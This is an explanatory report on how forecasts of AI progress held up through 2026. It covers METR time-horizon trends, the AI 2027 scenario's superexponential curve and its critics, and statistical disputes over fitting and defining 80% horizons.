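In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

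| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

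FrontierMath consists of extremely hard math problems with answers that a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Todd had not expected a FrontierMath score of 97% until 2030.

Forecasts were furthest off on new mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

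Some forecasts held up. Todd predicted an 80% horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026 and considers that forecast on track. He also agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. His median forecast of $225 billion for frontier companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his stated ranges and two were much too slow.

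These misses all come from the same 18 months, and one unexpectedly fast period could have caused most of them. They are therefore weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of misses spread over a longer period would be.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He often placed his forecasts halfway between the slow long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster one continued. He also failed to appreciate that benchmark scores tend to follow curves on which going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

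Understanding the second point would have helped, but only with the right starting value. Epoch AI, in a review of forecasts for 2025, gives a FrontierMath score of 2% at the start, or 24% once OpenAI's o3 is included, and 40.7% at the end. Suppose a forecaster assumed that the odds of a correct answer would grow by the same factor again in 2026:

- Starting from 2%, the odds grew about 34-fold in 2025, which gives a score of 96% at the end of 2026.
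- Starting from 24%, they grew about 2.2-fold, which gives 60%.

The first answer is close to what happened, but a forecaster at the end of 2025 had no obvious reason to ignore o3.

Forecasts made a year ahead did better. In the same review, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly right. Forecasters expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, but the best score was 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was also too low, by 20 points.

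### The AI 2027 horizon forecast

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with a forecast of time horizons at 80% reliability. The forecast divided most of the probability about equally between an exponential curve and a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. On the forecast's graph, the superexponential curve reached about 4 hours at the end of 2025.

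In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 80% time horizon at 25 minutes. A commenter on tdo's post about the result called it strong evidence against the superexponential curve. Another noted that *AI 2027* predicted a top SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of that month, while the actual best was 75%. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. No model reached 3 hours until April 2026, so the curve was at least four months early.

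The gap looks much larger when the forecasts are compared with real work. Naam calculates that the horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own research work, and 114 times as long as Google's. But horizons extrapolated from current capability scores are themselves 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones, so the scenario's horizons appear to be about 3.4 times too long (111 / 33) on benchmark-style tasks. The rest of the gap comes from the difference between those tasks and real research, and would remain even if the forecasters had predicted METR's results perfectly.

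Other parts of the scenario were too slow. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to the pace of AI progress in November was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, before METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project judged that events overall had moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Todd considers this one of the best records of any forecast. The scenario described the course of events its authors thought single most likely, which was faster than their median forecasts.

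The superexponential curve drew criticism soon after publication, mainly because its shape determined so much of the result. In the authors' model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, all the doublings together take:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + ... = 10T

If the first doubling takes four months, the model's horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 seconds. Critics also showed that two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, could both fit METR's data closely, even though by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The model also started every simulation from exactly 15 minutes, although METR's estimates had wide error bars.

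Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to change the model, but still disagreed about method. The modelers argue that growth will be faster than exponential because AI will eventually beat people at coding tasks of any length. The disappointing horizons of 2025 count against the particular curve on the graph, but they don't refute this argument, which is about where the trend ends up.

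### Why a good fit does not settle the future

Consider two curves for the horizon H in hours, t months after a model reaches one hour. The first doubles every four months. The second starts with a doubling time of five months and speeds up gradually:

steady: H = 2^(t/4)

accelerating: H = 2^(0.2t + 0.0025t²)

Suppose METR has measurements only for the first 20 months.

| Months | Steady curve | Accelerating curve |
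|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 10 | 5.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 20 | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| 30 | 181 hours | 304 hours |
| 40 | 1,024 hours | 4,096 hours |
| 60 | 32,768 hours | 2.1 million hours |

Within the measured period, the two curves never differ by more than about 19%, far less than the error in a single model's horizon. Twenty months later they differ fourfold, and after another 20 months, 64-fold. Measuring more models would help to tell the curves apart, but a mistake that affects long tasks more than short ones could bend the measured curve by as much as the two curves differ.

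Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found the same problem in METR's actual results. His Bayesian model gives each AI an ability and each task a difficulty that depends partly on how long the task takes humans and partly on chance. He tried four curves for how ability changes over time. On METR's logarithmic graph, the first is a straight line, meaning the horizon grows exponentially at a steady rate. The second (quadratic) bends upwards, the third (power law) can bend either way, and the fourth levels off.

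All four fitted the data about equally well, and their probabilities matched the observed success rates almost equally closely. Their average dates for reaching long horizons at 50% reliability were very different:

| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
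| Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The data barely changed his initial range for that date, so the result mostly reflected his assumptions.

Thomas Kwa of METR suggested in reply that including models going back to 2019 would rule out some of the curves. Moss added them, and the curves still fitted almost equally well. The data can exclude more extreme shapes, however. METR's original study found that an exponential fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. METR avoids fitting a curve that levels off, because when growth has not yet slowed, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

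A trend that fits past data well can also fail without warning. A line fitted to OpenAI's pretraining losses up to February 2026 would have badly underestimated how far they fell afterward.

### Are 80% horizons ten times too high?

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty, but a 95% chance on the easier half of one-hour tasks and a 40% chance on the harder half. It would then complete 67.5% of randomly chosen one-hour tasks, and would reach 80% only on shorter ones.

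For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's model gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty but only 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen tasks. METR's figure was 15 minutes.

Kwa replied that METR already comes closer to the second definition, because it fits its curve to all the runs at each task length, including those on hard tasks. Moss agreed that he was wrong to say METR measured success on average tasks, though he thought its method matched neither definition exactly. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model with the same definition as Moss, but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models.

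The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. If a task labeled one hour really takes four, AI models will fail it more often than other one-hour tasks, and Moss's model will overestimate how much difficulty varies. That makes the tenfold correction doubtful, although its underlying definition is the one that matters to someone giving work to an AI.

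The dispute matters less for dates than for what people can delegate now. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, so correcting it would delay a milestone by about 14 months at the 4.3-month doubling time that Moss estimates for steady growth. By comparison, his straight-line and quadratic extrapolations give dates for a 125-year horizon that are two and a half years apart.

### What broke the extrapolations

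Horizons grew faster than the seven-month trend as companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, which probably explains much of the difference. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending and companies could no longer scale it up as quickly. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, so that forecast has also been too slow so far.

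The same method led to an error in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning would produce a jump to 8-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR measured a horizon above 8 hours about six months later. Greenblatt calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress was faster but did not jump.

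**Saturated tests.** In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. When Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours in February, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, so the revised one looks too high. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed the tasks, and she had warned that it might struggle to build tasks that could measure the true figure.

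Commenters on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* noticed that the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was close to the existing trend even though its 50% horizon had jumped, and some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the 50% figure. METR (2026) explained in March that the results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of the task suite. That month METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the newest horizons most and so made recent growth look slightly too fast.

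After 2023, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year. If task horizons had grown at that rate, they would have been under 5 hours by November 2026. Their growth sped up instead, so a forecast based on chip sales would have been much too low. Chip sales are only a rough guide to the compute behind a particular model, so this doesn't refute the forecast that horizons will grow more slowly if companies' own compute growth slows around 2028.

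The AI Futures Model accounted for automation but still underestimated how much AI would speed up its own development. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up implied by METR's study of Anthropic. If METR overestimated how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, the underestimate is smaller than it appears.
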